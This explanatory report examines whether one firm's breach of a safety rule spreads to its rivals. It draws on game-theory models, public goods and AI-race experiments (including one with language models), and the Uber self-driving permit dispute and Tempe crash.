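This argument is weak because it assumes that every punishment takes the same effort. A lone defector may be the largest firm in the industry, with better lawyers than the regulator and millions of customers who like its product. One case against such a firm could occupy a small agency for years, leaving it little time for other firms.

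### Who pays for the punishment

If no regulator will act, the compliant firms may have to punish the defector themselves. Suppose firm 1's defection costs each of the other nine firms 1, and a lawsuit that would force firm 1 to comply costs 5. The lawsuit would save the nine firms 9 in total but save the firm that brings it only 1, so each would rather leave it to another. Following the rule while leaving others to pay for punishing defectors is called *second-order free riding*.

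In *Sustainable institutionalized punishment requires elimination of second-order free-riders*, Perc (2012) simulated players on a grid. Some players contributed to a public good and also paid 1 into a fund for punishing others. Players who contributed nothing were fined, and in one version those who contributed but didn't pay for punishment were fined half as much. Refusing to pay saved a player 1, so it was worthwhile whenever half the full fine was less than 1. When the full fine was 1.99, the players who refused eventually drove out those who paid, and when it was 2.01, the reverse happened. Under the right conditions, the fund could stay solvent with up to half the players defecting, but it collapsed if even a small share contributed without paying for punishment.

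The problem may be less severe if firms can foresee a collapse. In the original ten-firm industry, which has no penalties, firm 10 would lose a net benefit of 8.5 if firm 1's defection spread to everyone. It would therefore gain by paying for the whole lawsuit itself, and so would firms 7, 8 and 9. But each of the four has a reason to wait for one of the others to sue, and by the time one does, several firms may have defected.

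Taking turns at punishing is another possible solution. *Probabilistic sharing solves the problem of costly punishment* (Chen, Szolnoki and Perc, 2014) presents a model in which chance decides which cooperators have to punish in each round, and those players split the cost. In one set of simulations on a grid, defectors won when every cooperator always punished, because the cost was too high. Cooperators won when chance assigned the job to half of them at a time. In a population where everyone mixes freely, this arrangement can sustain full cooperation only if more than half the players cooperate at the start. Nine compliant firms out of ten would meet that condition, but the model also requires fines that are large and frequent enough.

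Players in this model can't refuse when their turn comes, but a real firm could, so somebody would have to enforce the rota, perhaps an industry body with the power to punish its members.

### Sharing a reputation with the defector

Careful firms also have a reason to respond when outsiders can't tell them apart from the defector. In Tirole's *A Theory of Collective Reputations* (1993), outsiders see each member's past conduct only imperfectly, so they judge members partly by the group's record. Newcomers can therefore suffer for what earlier members did. King, Lenox and Barnett later applied similar reasoning to industries, describing an industry's firms as sharing a "reputation commons".

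*Firms and Collective Reputation* (Bachmann, Ehrlich and colleagues, 2023) estimates that after Volkswagen's cheating on emissions tests became public in 2015, other German carmakers' annual sales in the United States fell by 34.6%, and buyers valued their vehicles at $2,057 less on average. Both declines occurred even though some buyers switched from Volkswagen to other German brands. Customers may therefore spread the blame for a breach to the firms that seem most like the defector, whether or not those firms are subject to the rule.

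A shared reputation gives careful firms a stake in how their rivals behave, but only a weak reason to improve their own behavior. A firm that pays for extra care gets only a small part of the benefit, as it would if it paid for shared research.

Firms may instead respond as the chemical industry did after the Bhopal disaster, when it introduced Responsible Care, a voluntary program that included safety outreach to local communities. In December 1984, a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed between 3,000 and 10,000 people. Barnett and King (2008), in *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors*, examined how 92 other accidents between 1980 and 2000 affected the share prices of firms with chemical operations. Before Bhopal, an average accident at one firm cost others in the same line of business about 0.3% of their share price. In the five years after Bhopal, the loss was about 1.1%.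 It became negligible once the industry had introduced Responsible Care.

The program may have done more for the industry's image than for its conduct. Earlier studies that Barnett and King cite found that members did not reduce their pollution faster than other firms, but members gave thousands of plant tours and their trade association spent millions on advertising. Pollution and accidents are different problems, so members may have become safer in ways those studies did not measure. Still, firms can protect their reputation either by preventing accidents or by reassuring people about them, and reassurance may cost less.

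Keeping quiet about a rival's breach may cost a firm even less. Suppose a firm discovers a hidden breach at a rival, and reporting it would cost every firm in the industry 1.1% of its value. If the firm stays silent, there is a 30% chance that a journalist will expose the breach anyway and cost each firm 3%, so the expected loss is 0.9%. A firm that cared only about its share price would therefore say nothing. Reporting a rival hurts the reporting firm more when the firms' reputations are more closely linked.

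A shared reputation can even make care less worthwhile. In Tirole's theory, people in a group assumed to be corrupt gain little from being honest, so the corruption can persist. *Weak links and the management of reputational interdependencies* argues that an industry's reputation increasingly depends on its weakest member. If customers judge the ten-firm industry entirely by firm 1, extra care by the other nine won't improve their reputation until firm 1 reforms or leaves.

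When one firm's defection makes customers willing to pay more for proof of safety, careful firms have a reason to separate themselves from the defector. For example, a safety certificate might cost a careful firm 2 but a careless firm 6, because the careless firm would have to fix its faults first. If customers will pay only 1 extra for a certified product, no firm buys the certificate. If a scandal raises that premium to 4, careful firms buy the certificate and careless firms don't, so customers can tell them apart.

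No outside auditor certified that Responsible Care members followed the program's rules, and Barnett and King found no evidence that membership gave a firm extra protection from the harm caused by other firms' accidents.

### When one firm's lapse makes another's care more valuable

Safety efforts can also be *strategic substitutes*, meaning that one firm's lapse makes the other firms want to do more. This can happen when all the firms benefit from the same information.

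Suppose two firms build their products on the same software component, which has a 10% chance of containing a flaw that would cost each of them 100. A test costs 6 and catches the flaw 80% of the time, and a firm that finds the flaw tells the other. If the first firm is already testing, a second test reduces the other firm's expected loss only from 2 to 0.4, which is less than the test costs. If the first firm doesn't test, the same test reduces the other firm's expected loss from 10 to 2, so it is worth running.

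| Expected cost to one firm, including its test | Other firm tests | Other firm does not test |
|---|---|---|
| It tests | 6.4 | 8 |
| It does not test | 2 | 10 |

If a rule requires both firms to test, each would like to break it as long as the other keeps testing. Once one firm openly stops, the other has a selfish reason to keep testing, or to start if it had been secretly skipping its tests.

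Game theorists call this a game of *chicken*. Each firm wants the other to do the testing, and whichever can credibly stop first does better. The defection doesn't spread, but it benefits the defector, whose cost falls from 6.4 to 2. It also makes the products less safe than when both firms followed the rule, because doing one test instead of two raises the chance of missing an existing flaw from 4% to 20%.

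### From a scandal to a law

A defection from a voluntary rule can lead a government to make the rule binding. In the ten-firm model, a law with an expected penalty of 2 would restore compliance even after every firm had defected. Firms 9 and 10 would return at once, lowering the others' costs until they all returned. This assumes the regulator can punish every defector, since a single fine spread across ten firms would bring none of them back.

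The prospect of a law may also keep firms compliant. Suppose the law would cost each firm 3 in paperwork, and a second defection would raise the chance that it passes from 40% to 80%. Defecting would add 1.2 to Firm 2's expected costs, more than enough to deter it.

But officials may respond to the industry's overall record instead. If the same 40-point difference depended equally on the conduct of all nine remaining firms, each firm would change the chance by only about 4.4 points. The threat would be worth only 0.13 to firm 2, so it would defect. To deter the next firm, officials need to make clear that one more breach could determine how they respond.

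Laws that follow a scandal can also treat careful and careless firms alike. According to Barnett and King, the US government couldn't determine which firms had contributed to toxic waste dumps, so it charged all chemical producers a fee to help fund the Superfund cleanup program. A firm that has to pay whether or not it was careful gains no new reason to be careful.

A law may also come too late. Even Responsible Care, which needed no legislation, took five years after Bhopal to issue its first codes. If each firm in the ten-firm chain takes six months to follow the one before it, seven firms will be defecting by the time a law that takes three years arrives. The penalty might bring them back into compliance, but it would not help people their products had already harmed. Firms that see a law coming may also rush risky products to market, especially if they expect it to exempt anything already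 on sale.

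## What do experiments show about one rule-breaker in a group?

The models above make assumptions about how firms react to a rule-breaker. Laboratory experiments can test some of these assumptions on people, because researchers can randomly assign who meets a rule-breaker and who can punish one.

Most of the experiments use a public goods game like the shared research example. Four people each receive 20 tokens, which they can keep or put into a common project. Every token in the project pays 0.4 tokens to each of the four. Contributing a token therefore costs the contributor 0.6 tokens and gives the other three a total of 1.2. If all four contribute everything, each ends up with 32 tokens, compared with 20 if nobody contributes.

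### How far people copy each other

In *Are people conditionally cooperative?* (Fischbacher, Gächter and Fehr, 2001), 44 students in Zurich played this game once, so nobody could gain by building a reputation. Each student filled in a table stating how much they would contribute for each average amount, from 0 to 20, that the other three might give.

Half the students (22) were conditional cooperators, who gave more when the others gave more. Another 13 (about 30%) gave nothing, however much the others gave. Six roughly matched the others up to about 10 tokens, then gave less as the others gave more, and three fitted none of these patterns. A later study in Russia, Herrmann and Thöni's *Measuring conditional cooperation* (2009), found a similar share of conditional cooperators but a different mix of types among the rest.

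Only four of the 22 conditional cooperators matched the others' contributions exactly, and most of the rest gave somewhat less. Fischbacher and colleagues argue that this shortfall, together with the free riders, explains why contributions fall in almost every public goods experiment that lasts several rounds.

Suppose, for example, that a group of four has one free rider and three people who each give 10 in the first round and then match the average of what the others gave in the previous round. Each of the three sees two people giving 10 and one giving nothing, so each gives 6.7 in the second round. In the third round they each give 4.4, and their contributions keep falling by a third every round.

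In a group of ten with one free rider, the other nine would cut their contributions by a ninth each round, so their contributions would fall by half in about six rounds, compared with two in the group of four. In a pair, the matching player would stop contributing after one round. So one free rider lowers contributions more slowly in a larger group, but they still fall toward zero.

In the ten-firm chain, by contrast, a gap in the thresholds could stop the erosion completely. Thresholds suit a permit rule fairly well, because a firm either has a permit or doesn't. But a firm can cut its testing hours a little at a time, and then there may be no gap at which the decline stops.

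The same arithmetic is another reason to be careful about blaming a defector. If everyone in a group gives 90% of what the others gave in the previous round, contributions fall by 10% a round even though nobody is free riding. So a slow decline in an industry's safety work after a famous defection might have happened without it.

### What changes when people can punish

In *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments*, Fehr and Gächter (2000) had 112 students play the public goods game for ten rounds with punishment and ten rounds without it. In the punishment rounds, players saw what each other member of their group had contributed and could then pay to reduce other members' earnings. Some students stayed in the same group of four throughout, while others joined a new random group every round.

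| Average contribution (out of 20) | Without punishment | With punishment |
|---|---|---|
| New group each round, all rounds | 3.7 | 11.5 |
| New group each round, last round | 1.9 | 12.3 |
| Same group, all rounds | 7.5 | 17.0 |
| Same group, last round | 3.2 | 18.2 |

Contributions jumped as soon as punishment became possible and dropped as soon as it ended. In fixed groups, 82.5% of the students contributed everything they had in the last round with punishment, while 53% of the same students contributed nothing in the last round without it.

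People regularly paid to punish strangers they were unlikely to meet again, which a purely selfish player would never have done. This is encouraging because it shows that many players didn't leave the cost of punishing to others, a problem known as second-order free riding. In a 1999 working-paper version of the study, Fehr and Gächter attributed the willingness to punish to anger, which was stronger the further a free rider fell below the group's standard.

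Punishment worked partly because it was cheap. A player could spend 1 token to cut another player's earnings for that round by 10%. Suppose three players contribute all 20 tokens and the fourth contributes nothing. The free rider earns 44, while the others earn 24 each. If each of the three spends 1 token on punishment, the free rider's earnings fall to 30.8, just below the 32 it would have earned by contributing. The players also don't need a lawyer or any evidence beyond what is on their screens.

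The players often punished more heavily than this. In the fixed groups, someone who gave at least 14 tokens less than the others' average lost about two-thirds of their earnings for the round. When players in these groups were punished for giving less than 20 tokens, they gave more in the next round 89% of the time, by an average of 4.6 tokens.

The benefits of punishment took several rounds to exceed its cost. Fixed groups earned less with punishment than without it for the first three rounds, but about 20% more by the last. Groups whose members changed every round earned more with punishment only in the last two rounds. Some players also punished people who had given more than average. Revenge for earlier punishment was one possible motive given in a questionnaire. Firms could also retaliate, for instance by reporting whoever reported them.

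Knowing who has defected seems to do little good if nobody can act on it. In the comparison above, players without the power to punish saw only their group's total contribution, so the extra information given to the other players may have made the difference. But Fehr and Gächter also ran two sessions in which players saw each person's contribution and couldn't punish anyone, and contributions were no higher.

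### Groups with a known number of bad apples

In Fehr and Gächter's experiment, free riders turned up by chance. De Oliveira, Croson and Eckel (2014), in *One bad apple?*, measured people's preferences first and then formed groups with different numbers of selfish members. Groups with more selfish members did worse, both because the selfish members contributed less and because they led the conditional cooperators to contribute less. The second effect grew with the number of selfish members.

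This is some of the clearest evidence that defection can erode cooperation. The researchers assigned people to groups, so the conditional cooperators can't have given less simply because similar people tend to group together.

Telling people about the mix of types in their group did not change these results. People may therefore respond more to what a free rider does than to hearing that one is present. If so, a company's reputation for carelessness would weaken its rivals' compliance less than an actual breach would.

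Information may still matter when players can also communicate. In *Making good cider out of bad apples*, Nagatsu, Larsen and colleagues (2018) found that, in pairs of players, common knowledge that the players were selfish types slightly reduced contributions on its own. But letting them signal how much they expected from each other raised cooperation among would-be free riders.

*The Bad Apple Effect and Social Value Orientation in Public-Goods Dilemmas* reports two small studies, with 96 and 84 participants, in which one uncooperative group member reduced cooperation both among people who mainly look after themselves and among those who usually consider others. A firm with a strong safety culture might therefore be more easily influenced by a rival's rule-breaking than it believes.

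Kerr and colleagues (2009), in *How many bad apples does it take to spoil the whole barrel?*, found that the threat of exclusion stopped people from following the example of a few uncooperative group members. The threat was not enough when many members, such as a majority, were uncooperative, and it may have worked better in smaller groups.

This fits the argument that a lone defector is easier to deal with than several. It also suggests that an industry association could limit the damage by threatening to expel members, if it acts early and firms value their membership. Exclusion was a credible threat in the experiments because the researchers built it into the game, but an association that depends on its largest member's fees might not be willing to expel that member.

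Kerr and colleagues also cite evidence that a few uncooperative members influence a group more than the same number of cooperative ones. In the ten-firm chain, persuading the first defector to comply again brought the other firms back into compliance. But if bad examples influence firms more than good ones do, restoring compliance will be harder than undermining it.

Angelovski, Di Cagno and colleagues (2018) arranged players in a circle, where each played a separate two-person game with each neighbor. They found that nearby contributions depended on where the defectors sat. Firms that share customers or suppliers with a defector probably resemble its neighbors in the circle.

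### Cheating by insiders and outsiders

A rule-breaker's influence may depend on whether others see him as part of their group. In an experiment in *Contagion and differentiation in unethical behavior* (Gino, Ayal and Ariely, 2009), an actor posing as a participant finished a task impossibly fast and left with the maximum reward, making it obvious that he had cheated. The other participants cheated more if he seemed to belong to their group, and less if he seemed to belong to a different one.

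If firms behaved like this, they would copy a breach by a respected peer, but the same breach by a disliked newcomer would make established firms more careful. This would help explain when a defection weakens compliance and when it strengthens it.

However, this result is hard to rely on because of later findings about two of the researchers. In 2021, the research blog Data Colada showed that a 2012 paper on honesty co-authored by Gino and Ariely contained fabricated data, and the journal retracted it. In 2023, the blog reported signs of tampering in four of Gino's papers, including that one. Harvard concluded that Gino had committed research misconduct and revoked her tenure in 2025. Gino and Ariely deny fabricating data.

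The 2009 paper was not one of the four, but that doesn't show its data are sound. Other teams' bad-apple experiments support its less surprising finding, that people copy a bad example. Those experiments didn't compare insiders with outsiders, so they aren't evidence for the claim that an outsider's cheating makes people more honest.

### People in an AI race

The race experiment by Fernández Domingos and Han includes the pressure to get ahead of a rival, which public goods games leave out. They recruited adults online, paired them, and asked each to play a company developing a technology. Their main analysis covers 338 people and 2,888 decisions.

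The winner received a prize of 100 points, worth £2, and tied players split it. A winning or tied player who had a setback lost everything they had earned in the race. The chance of a setback was the maximum risk multiplied by the share of rounds in which the player had chosen the unsafe option. If the maximum was 60%, a player who chose the unsafe option in half the rounds faced a 30% risk. Players who lost the race kept the points they had earned along the way.

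The following table shows what these rules imply for a race of nine rounds, the average length, if each player must keep the same option throughout.

| One player's expected points | Maximum risk 10% | Maximum risk 60% | Maximum risk 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both always safe | 59 | 59 | 59 |
| It is unsafe, the rival is safe | 109 | 49 | 12 |
| It is safe, the rival is unsafe | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Both always unsafe | 61 | 27 | 7 |

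At 10%, a player does better by being unsafe, whatever the rival does. At 60% and 90%, each player does best by matching the other, as in the assurance game between the two airlines. The table is only a rough guide to the real players' incentives because they could switch between rounds, allowing other strategies.

Unsafe play was almost equally common when the maximum risk was 60% and when it was 90%. People's appetite for risk, measured in a separate gambling task, predicted very little about how often they chose the unsafe option. Fernández Domingos and Han had registered in advance the hypotheses that people would play more safely at 90% and that appetite for risk would predict how often they played unsafely.

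The researchers added the version with a 10% risk after their first results differed from their model's predictions. Their statistical tests suggest somewhat more unsafe play at 10% than at the higher risks, although this contradicts one figure caption.

The most relevant finding, which was exploratory, is that players tended to answer a rival's unsafe move with one of their own. The coefficient was 0.64, which means the odds of an unsafe reply were about 1.9 times as high after an unsafe move as after a safe one. For example, a player with a 50% chance of choosing the unsafe option after a rival's safe move would have about a 65% chance after an unsafe move.

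In any single round, the unsafe option earned 1.4 points more than the safe one whatever the rival did, so the immediate payoffs don't explain why players copied a rival's unsafe move. Those who did were probably thinking about the race as a whole or responding in kind.

The size of the effect is uncertain. In the type of regression that Fernández Domingos and Han planned in advance, the coefficient was only 0.28, which would raise a 50% chance to about 57%, and it narrowly missed the usual standard of statistical significance (p = 0.057). This regression allows for some pairs being more reckless than others throughout the race. If it is right, part of what looks like copying is a difference between pairs, much like Manski's problem of the person and the mirror. But the regression may understate the effect, because two players who keep copying each other's unsafe moves will become a reckless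 pair.

The evidence that falling behind leads to unsafe play is weaker, despite the paper's title. After a round in which both players had chosen the safe option, being a full step behind raised the odds of an unsafe choice by about a third. The effect was barely significant in one version of the analysis (p = 0.048) and not significant in another (p = 0.11). It largely disappeared if either player had just made an unsafe move. A player also falls a full step behind only after two rounds of playing safe against an unsafe rival, so the rival's last move seems to matter more than the gap.

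Players who began with an unsafe move tended to make more unsafe moves later. This suggests that some people were going to play unsafely anyway, just as some students contributed nothing no matter what the others did.

The experiment is weaker evidence about how firms respond to a single rule-breaker in an otherwise compliant industry. No rule required the safe option, and people chose the unsafe one in more than half of the first five rounds. Unsafe moves were therefore ordinary behavior, whereas it is unusual for a firm to see a rival openly break a rule. Players could also punish each other only by choosing the unsafe option themselves.

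### Language models in the same race

Fernández Domingos and Han also helped with a follow-up, *Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026), in which seven language models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic played the race. Before comparing the models' choices with the people's, the team reran the main regression on the same human data and got almost identical coefficients. This rules out a simple calculation error, but it isn't an independent replication.

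Over the first five rounds, people chose the unsafe option 56% of the time. OpenAI's GPT-5-nano did so 17% of the time and Google's Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite 83%, with the other models in between. OpenAI's GPT-5.4-nano came close to the human average at 54%, but its choices followed a different pattern.

Pham and colleagues measured how much each piece of information helped to predict a player's next choice. For people, the rival's last move accounted for 48% of the total predictive importance, far more than anything else. The share was 51% for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5, but only 7% for GPT-5.4-nano and 4% for GPT-5-nano. Two players can therefore be unsafe equally often while only one responds to its rival. How strongly a player responds to its rival matters more for predicting whether a defection will spread than how often it makes unsafe choices on average.

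Even a large share can mislead. Claude Opus 5 scored 43%, but it almost always chose the unsafe option when the maximum risk was low and almost never when it was high. It played against copies of itself, which did the same, so each copy's behavior predicted the other's even though both were probably reacting to the risk. Similarly, if two real firms drop a safety test after the same change in the law, it could look as if one had copied the other.

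The follow-up also included races with three, four and five players, but only for the two small OpenAI models. GPT-5-nano chose the unsafe option 16% of the time with three players, 27% with four and 22% with five. For GPT-5.4-nano, the figures were 84%, 87% and 84%. Neither model's rate rose or fell steadily as players were added. The payoffs and the length of the instructions also changed with the number of players, so these results can't show whether one unsafe player has less influence in a larger group.

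It is also unclear how well language models understand the game. In a separate check, the small model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but worked out how a move would change the state of the race only 22% of the time. Instructions that described a model's executive as a risk-taker rather than very cautious raised unsafe play by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. So the results are weak evidence about how companies would behave, though they show that the rules of a race alone don't determine how players respond to an unsafe rival.

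### How well students and pairs stand in for firms

Experiments with pairs probably overstate how quickly one firm's breach would spread through an industry with many firms, because a player in a pair has nobody else to follow. But large groups aren't necessarily safer overall, since cooperation in repeated prisoner's dilemmas becomes less common as the number of players rises, even when the rewards for defecting alone stay the same.

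The groups of four are closer to an industry with a few large firms, but their players were students who earned about $20 to $30 on average. A firm might have billions at stake, which could make it either more cautious or more tempted to break the rules. Its managers also answer to other people. Pairs of people who make joint decisions tend to be conditional cooperators too, but a board, unlike a pair of students, can be sued for what it decides.

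Punishment probably differs the most between the experiment and a real industry. In Fehr and Gächter's experiment it was cheap, immediate and impossible to appeal, and every player could see what each of the others had contributed. A firm that wants to punish a rival may have to prove the breach, pay for years of litigation and risk a countersuit. The large increase in contributions is therefore more like an upper limit on what compliant firms could achieve by themselves than a forecast. On the other hand, the players were anonymous and faced no regulators, customers or journalists, all of whom can hurt a real firm that defects even if its rivals do nothing.

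Firms also take longer to copy a defector than players in the race, who could respond to an unsafe move in the next round with one click. A manager who wants to drop a safety test because a rival has may first have to persuade engineers, lawyers and a board, any of whom might refuse or leak the plan. That could take months, during which everyone can see what happens to the rival.

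## Did other self-driving car companies copy the ones that broke testing rules?

No company with a California permit to test self-driving cars is known to have copied Uber after it began testing there without one in December 2016. Dozens more companies joined the state's public list of permit holders over the next two years. But California stopped Uber within a week, so rivals had little time to copy it, and a company that disliked the rules could legally avoid them by testing in another state.

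### Uber's week in San Francisco

The California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) had required testing permits since 2014. An application cost $150, and the company had to carry insurance and train its test drivers. The larger burden was that permit holders had to disclose, in public reports, every crash and every time a person took control from the software. Thanawala noted that Waymo, which grew out of Google's self-driving project, had disclosed 29 accidents since 2010. Uber had been testing in Pittsburgh since September and didn't have to release any information about crashes there.

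On December 12, Uber gave Brian Wiedenmeier, the head of the San Francisco Bicycle Coalition, a demonstration ride. Wiedenmeier warned Uber's staff that the cars were making unsafe right turns across bike lanes, according to ITPro's *Uber's self-driving trial hits red light in San Francisco* (2016). Uber promised to work on the problem and opened the service to the public two days later.

On December 14, 2016, passengers who ordered an ordinary Uber could be picked up by a self-driving Volvo with an Uber employee at the wheel. That afternoon the California DMV's chief counsel, Brian Soublet, wrote to Uber that the service was illegal and had to stop until the company got a permit. Quartz's *California’s DMV says Uber “must cease” operating its self-driving cars* (2016) reprints the letter. Soublet pointed out that 20 companies already had approval to test 130 cars, and that Uber's launch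 would have been legal if it had joined them. The dispute was therefore about the permit and the duties that came with it, not about whether the cars could be on the road.

Witnesses soon reported Uber's cars running red lights. Uber blamed its human drivers. It said one of these incidents showed why the cars needed constant monitoring, and argued that they therefore didn't need a permit.

On Friday, December 16, Uber told reporters that it would keep operating its self-driving cars. Neri and Tigno (2016), two lawyers in the state attorney general's office, threatened the same day to seek a court order against the company, in *'Department of Motor Vehicles' Communication to Uber*.

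On December 21, 2016, the California DMV revoked the registrations of 16 Uber cars, saying Uber hadn't properly marked them as test vehicles. This took the cars off the road without a judge having to decide whether they were autonomous. The DMV also made it easy for Uber to return, saying it could issue a permit less than 72 hours after receiving a completed application, and its director promised to personally help speed up the process, according to Etopia News' *California DMV revokes Uber’s driverless cars’ registrations* (2016).

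Uber turned down the offer, loaded the cars onto trucks and sent them to Arizona, which required no special permit. But on March 2, 2017, it announced that it would apply for a permit in California, according to Fortune's *Uber Wants a Permit to Restart Its Self-Driving Car Pilot in California* (2017). Six days later it had a permit for two cars.

### The argument that rivals could have reused

Uber based its claim that its cars weren't autonomous on the wording of California law, which covered cars that could drive without a person's active physical control or monitoring. In *Statement from Anthony Levandowski on Self-Driving in San Francisco*, Levandowski, who ran Uber's self-driving unit, compared Uber's cars to those with Tesla's Autopilot, a driver assistance system. Thousands of cars with such technology were already driving in the Bay Area without testing permits, and Levandowski said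 the DMV had never explained what made Uber's different.

Uber argued that a car that needed a human monitor wasn't autonomous. A lawyer could defend that as a literal reading of the law, the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith told Pritchard and Liedtke in *Uber self-driving cars hit the streets of San Francisco*. But the state's testing rules required a human driver in every test car, so under Uber's reading, no company testing immature technology under those rules would have needed a permit. Smith said lawmakers had seen the permit as an interim step toward public use.

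The DMV therefore had much more at stake than 16 cars. If Uber had won, many permit holders could have stopped publishing their crashes.

In March 2017 the DMV proposed new definitions that made the argument harder to use. Under California DMV's *Initial Statement of Reasons* (2017), a car would be in autonomous mode when its technology did the driving "with or without" a person actively monitoring the road. The proposal also adopted the engineering society SAE's scale, which runs from Level 0 (no automation) to Level 5 (full automation). The testing rules would cover cars designed for Level 3 and above, where the system does all the driving at least some of the time, but not Level 2 systems, which steer and control speed while a person watches the road.

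The DMV said it made the changes because people at its public workshops had asked for standard engineering terms. The timing suggests that Uber's challenge mattered too, but the proposal was part of a larger set of rules for driverless cars that California had been planning for years. Excluding Level 2 also confirmed the exemption that Uber had pointed to in its comparison with Tesla.

### What the permit counts show

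The number of companies with permits kept rising after Uber broke the testing rules. Fortune's *Uber Gets Permit to Bring Self-Driving Cars Back to California* (2017) gives the number as 26, not counting Uber, on the day Uber got its permit. The count for 2018 comes from Consumer Watchdog, a campaign group, and later counts are from the DMV.

| Date | Companies with a permit to test with a driver |
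|---|---|
| December 2016 | 20 |
| March 2017 | 26, besides Uber |
| Early 2018 | 50 |
| Early 2019 | 62 |
| Early 2020 | 64 |
| Early 2024 | 38 |
| March 2025 | 30 |

The newcomers are better evidence than the original 20 companies, which already had permits. Those 20 had paid the fee, trained their drivers and set up their reporting, so they would have saved little by dropping out. Newcomers had done none of this and could have argued, as Uber did, that they didn't need a permit. At least 30 companies applied for one in little more than a year.

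But the counts include only companies that complied, so they would miss a company that copied Uber by quietly testing without a permit, or by never coming to California. The industry was also growing quickly, so the counts could have risen even if Uber's example kept some companies from applying. If 40 companies would have applied without that example and only 30 did, the counts wouldn't show the missing 10. A company could also hold a permit without using it. Volkswagen, Tesla and a small company called Wheego all reported no autonomous testing on California's public roads in the year after Uber's defection.

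Companies reported fewer autonomous miles on California's public roads that year than the year before, and an article republished by Consumer Watchdog suggested that the state might be losing its place as the center of testing. Waymo alone accounts for the fall in miles. It reported about 353,000 miles to the DMV, down from about 636,000, while it was expanding its tests in Arizona. Waymo had chosen the Phoenix area in April 2016, eight months before Uber's trucks arrived, so it can't have been following Uber there.

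The largest gap in the evidence is how rivals would have responded if California had done nothing. A company that wanted to copy Uber had seven days to act before the DMV revoked the registrations, and few boards decide that quickly. The case shows only how rivals responded to a breach that the regulator punished almost at once.

Permit holders also had a reason, unrelated to Uber, to stay on good terms with the DMV. Most of them hoped to run cars with no driver one day, which would require further permits from the same agency. A company that avoided filing embarrassing crash reports in 2016 might have faced a slower approval later.

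At least one other company worried about the industry's shared reputation. When asked about the permit rules that week, Waymo's chief executive, John Krafcik, wouldn't discuss Uber but said it could be bad if a competitor took "unnecessary risks".

### The move to Arizona

Copying Uber's defiance was risky, but any company could legally copy its move to Arizona. In its launch announcement, Uber had implicitly warned California that it had other places to go, praising Arizona, Nevada, Florida and Pittsburgh as leaders in avoiding complex rules and saying it hoped California would take a similar view.

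Arizona's governor, Doug Ducey, said that his state welcomed Uber's cars "with open arms and wide open roads" while California was holding back innovation with bureaucracy, in a statement quoted in Automotive Fleet's *Uber Ends Self-Driving Pilot in San Francisco* (2016). Under an order that Ducey had signed in 2015, companies didn't have to apply before testing. The only special requirement for operating a self-driving car was that someone, inside the car or elsewhere, had to be able to direct it if necessary.

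By early 2018 about half of Uber's 200 self-driving cars were in Arizona, according to Lincoln Daily News' *Arizona governor suspends Uber's ability to test self-driving cars*. California's penalty had forced Uber out of that state, but within about two months the company had been carrying passengers in Arizona.

Any local penalty is weaker when companies can go elsewhere. Suppose a permit's reporting duties cost a company 4 units a year, and losing access to California would cost it 10 if it had nowhere else to test. The threat of losing access is then enough to make it comply. But if Arizona offers roads that are nearly as useful, so that losing California costs only 3, the threat no longer works, even if California's regulator is just as strict.

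Uber's return suggests that losing California hurt it more than that. The state was Uber's home and the industry's main testing ground, and Uber came back even though it could have stayed in Arizona indefinitely. Arizona was more useful as an extra test site than as a replacement.

### The Tempe crash and the rivals who paused

On the evening of March 18, 2018, an Uber test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The NTSB, the federal board that investigates serious transportation accidents, reported in 2019 that the car's sensors had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, but the software failed to classify her correctly or predict her path. The operator's phone account was streaming a television show. Uber had cut the number of operators in each car from two to one about five months before the crash, and it had no formal safety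 plan or dedicated safety manager.

There is only thin evidence that the crash happened because a rule-breaking company could move to a more lenient state. Uber wasn't breaking Arizona's testing rules, because Arizona had hardly any. California's rules might not have prevented the crash either. The state's permit required trained operators, earlier testing in controlled conditions and crash reports, but the requirements the NTSB described don't include a second operator. The Tempe operator had completed three weeks of training and had driven the same route 73 times in autonomous mode.

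The crash matters here for a different reason. It shows what the other companies did when one company's carelessness became famous.

Uber stopped testing in every city after a fatal crash involving one of its cars. *Toyota suspends self-driving car tests after Uber death* (2018) reported that Toyota paused its tests on public roads in Japan, California and Michigan so that its drivers could "emotionally process" the crash, but continued some tests on closed circuits. Nvidia also paused, and a Hyundai executive said the company would proceed more carefully, according to The Drive. Officials in Boston asked another developer, nuTonomy, to stop testing temporarily. BMW said the crash would not affect its project. Waymo's Krafcik contrasted his company with Uber, saying he was confident that Waymo's technology could have handled the situation.

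None of these companies is known to have used the crash as a reason to be less careful, but the pauses in testing are weak evidence that they became more careful. Toyota said it paused because of its drivers' feelings and planned to resume at an appropriate time. A pause of a few weeks also costs much less than hiring a second operator for every car, so it may be better evidence of a company's concern for its image than of how it will test afterward.

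Arizona punished only Uber. On March 26 Ducey suspended the company's testing and called the crash an "unquestionable failure to comply" with the expectation that safety came first (Fortune, 2018). He could appeal only to an expectation because the state had no specific rule. In May Uber closed its Arizona program and let 300 test drivers go (Pullen, 2018, *Uber’s Autonomous Driving Program to Shut Down in Arizona Following Fatal Crash*).

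### Which rules the crash produced

Pennsylvania offers the clearest link between the crash and new rules. The state had no guidance for self-driving tests when Uber was testing in Pittsburgh before the crash. It published guidance in July 2018, and members of the task force that wrote it told the NTSB that the crash and how Uber tested had significantly influenced them. A company that wanted to test above 25 miles per hour had to put a second operator in the front of the car or give a single operator enhanced training. It also had to describe how it would deal with tired or inattentive operators. These requirements addressed some of the weaknesses that investigators found at Uber.

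Pennsylvania's permit was voluntary, but all six companies testing in the state applied for one. The state sent every application back for more information before approving it. Officials told the NTSB that companies wanted the permit because it served as a stamp of approval. Uber, one of the six, returned to public roads in December 2018 with two operators in each car, a camera that checked whether they were watching the road, and a new safety department.

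A similar federal voluntary scheme did much worse. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates vehicle safety, had invited developers to publish assessments of their own safety. By late 2019 only 16 had done so, although 62 companies had permits in California alone. NHTSA didn't check or approve the assessments, so publishing one did little to distinguish a careful company from a careless one. This probably explains much of the difference, though six companies dealing with one state are also easier to persuade than several dozen across the country.

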